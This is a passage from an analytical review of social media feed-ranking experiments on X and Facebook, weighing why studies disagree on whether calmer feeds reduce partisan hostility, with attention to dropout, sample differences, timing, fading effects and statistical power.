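Researchers can change more of a person's feed when more of it is political. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, about 32% of the posts participants viewed were political, including news and posts about social issues. For the median Facebook user in 2020, political posts and news together made up less than 14% of the feed, even assuming no overlap between the two.

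Changing a heavily political feed does not always have an effect, though. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, political posts made up 46.5% of the chronological feed and 50.2% of the ranked one, a difference of only about four percentage points, and switching users in either direction did not affect hostility. The amount of hostile content that a change adds or removes therefore explains more than the amount of politics already in the feed, although researchers have not varied the two separately.

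### Switching an algorithm on or off

Switching X's algorithm on changed opinions while switching it off did not, which may explain some of the null results on opinions from 2020.

A difference between the effects of adding and removing content can't explain the null results on hostility, because switching feeds in either direction didn't affect it. Piccardi and colleagues found that feelings grew colder when they added hostile posts and warmer when they demoted them. If feelings changed only when something harmful was added, demoting those posts should have had no effect.

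### Who answered the last survey

Among five experiments with comparable figures, the three that found an effect on hostility also lost the most people:

| Experiment | Share who answered a later survey | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | 47% | Yes |
| Stray and colleagues | 53% | Yes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 76% | Yes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 82% | Not detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 83% | Not detected |

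Dropout biases a comparison only if the feed change affects who leaves. If the new rankings annoyed some strong partisans so much that they quit, and less partisan people stayed in their place, the treatment group would look less hostile even if the feed had changed nobody's feelings. An effect as small as 0.027 SD could arise this way if just 5% of the treatment group's respondents had been replaced by people whose polarization fell by about half an SD more.

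The researchers checked whether dropout had biased their results and found no sign that it had. In both of their experiments, Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that the treatment changed how many people left or what kind of people left. Stray and colleagues ran similar checks, and Levy's two groups dropped out at equal rates. These checks can only use characteristics that the researchers measured, such as age, party and earlier answers, so they can't rule out every bias. But the pattern in the table may be a coincidence, since there are only five experiments, and those that used browser extensions or offered little money would have lost more people anyway.

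The samples also differed. Nyhan and colleagues weighted their results to represent Facebook users in general, while Piccardi and colleagues studied only partisans who used X on a computer. If partisans with political feeds react more strongly than others, both results could be correct for the populations studied. Nyhan and colleagues looked for larger effects among people who had seen more political content and found none, but their treatment removed so little hostility that this was a weak test of the idea.

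### Platform and election season

The platform alone does not explain the conflict, because Levy found his reduction on Facebook and the 2023 experiment on X found no effect on hostility. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the effect was smaller among people who had not been using X, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Election timing does not explain the conflicting results any better. The null results from 2020 fit Wagner's view that polarization is hardest to reduce during a campaign. But Piccardi and colleagues found their effect during the 2024 campaign, and Stray and colleagues collected most of their later survey answers in the final week before the vote. In the summer of 2023, with no national election under way, switching X's algorithm on or off did not change hostility.

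A combination of the two could still matter. Facebook in late 2020 had emergency measures against election rumors, while X in 2024 had looser moderation. X may have had more hostile content to remove, in which case the platform matters mainly because of how much hostility its feeds contain.

### Duration, and how quickly other treatments wear off

Longer experiments have not found larger effects, although they should if feeds change people slowly. The largest effect on warmth followed a single week of altered feeds. The three-month experiments on Facebook detected no effect, and the new rankings tested in 2024, which ran for up to four and a half months before the last survey, raised warmth by perhaps 0.7 degrees.

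Research on other ways to reduce partisan hostility suggests a reason for the conflicting results. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies in *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025). The treatments included correcting false beliefs about the other party, encouraging conversations with opponents, and showing calls for civility from party leaders. The average treatment shifted feelings by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. Rovine reports in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, a University of Pennsylvania news release, that three-quarters of the effect was gone after one week.

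Suppose a calmer feed works the same way, adding the same amount of warmth each week while three-quarters of the earlier gain wears off. The total would approach

1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3

times the first week's effect. One week would then be enough to show 75% of the lasting effect, and two weeks would show 94%. A three-month experiment would find hardly more than a two-week one, and Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees would level off at about 2.8. Nobody has measured how fast the effect of a feed wears off, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a feed could have a lasting effect that doesn't keep growing.

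Stray and colleagues argue that their experiment probably captured the long-run effect, because users generally adjust to a change in a platform within about three months. That estimate is based on industry experience and may not apply to people's feelings about a political party.

Feed changes have small effects compared with these other treatments. The 2.1-degree effect on X is about 40% of the average effect in Holliday and colleagues' review. Stray and colleagues compare that average with their own 1.5-degree effect, but part of theirs comes from people feeling less warmly toward their own party. They estimate that warmth toward the other party rose by about 0.7 degrees, which is 13% of the average.

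Some conversations reduce polarization much more at first. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (2022), Santoro and Broockman had Democrats and Republicans talk to each other about their perfect day. The conversations reduced polarization by about as much as it had risen over two decades, but the effect was gone within three months. A wide range of attitudes that matter for holding politicians to account did not improve. Similarly, the feed experiments changed feelings but not support for political violence.

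A feed's advantage is that it can keep working. If an effect of 5.4 degrees shrinks by three-quarters every week, its total over time is about the same as 3.9 degrees held for one week. A feed that kept people 0.7 degrees warmer would exceed that total in less than six weeks.

Repeating a treatment may not sustain its effect. In experiments with about 3,500 and 5,000 people, Holliday and colleagues gave some people several treatments at once and gave others the same treatment again later. Neither approach produced much larger or longer-lasting effects. A feed also repeats its treatment every day, so people might stop responding to it. But removing hostile posts differs from repeating a lesson because it takes away a possible cause of hostility. Holliday and colleagues conclude that lasting change probably requires dealing with political leaders and the incentives that reward conflict. Stray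 and colleagues argue that changing a platform's algorithm is one way to change those incentives, though their own experiment was too small to do so.

The release also says that partisan animosity rose 7% between 2016 and 2020. If that means 7 degrees on the same scale, animosity was rising by about 1.75 degrees a year, three times the long-run rate. The effect Piccardi and colleagues found would then equal a little over one year of recent change instead of three.

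### Features that changed together

The experiments that demoted hostile posts on X and like-minded sources on Facebook differ in at least eight ways: content, number of hostile posts removed, platform, year, duration, type of participants, outcome measure and sample size. If each had only two possible values, there would be 2⁸ = 256 possible designs. Researchers have tried about a dozen, so comparing the published results cannot isolate the effect of each feature.

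The hardest features to separate are the tone of the posts, the number removed and how political the feed was, because Piccardi and colleagues studied a large reduction in hostile posts among users with political feeds. The effect of the platform is also hard to separate from the effects of the year and the moderation rules in force. The 2020 experiments with null results shared an election, a company, a way of recruiting people and in several cases a control group, so they count as little more than one observation on whether the platform or the election season matters.

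Stray and colleagues' design comes closest to solving this problem. They tested five rankings at the same time, on the same platforms and with people recruited in the same way, so the content of the feed was the main difference between the groups. But each ranking had only about 1,400 people. By a common rule of thumb, the experiment could reliably distinguish two rankings only if their effects differed by at least about 0.06 SD, which is more than the estimated effect of the best ranking. The effects of Uprank Bridging and the version that also demoted hostile posts differed by 0.027 SD. To find out whether a difference of that size is real, researchers would need roughly 6,000 to 7,000 people per ranking, about five times as many.
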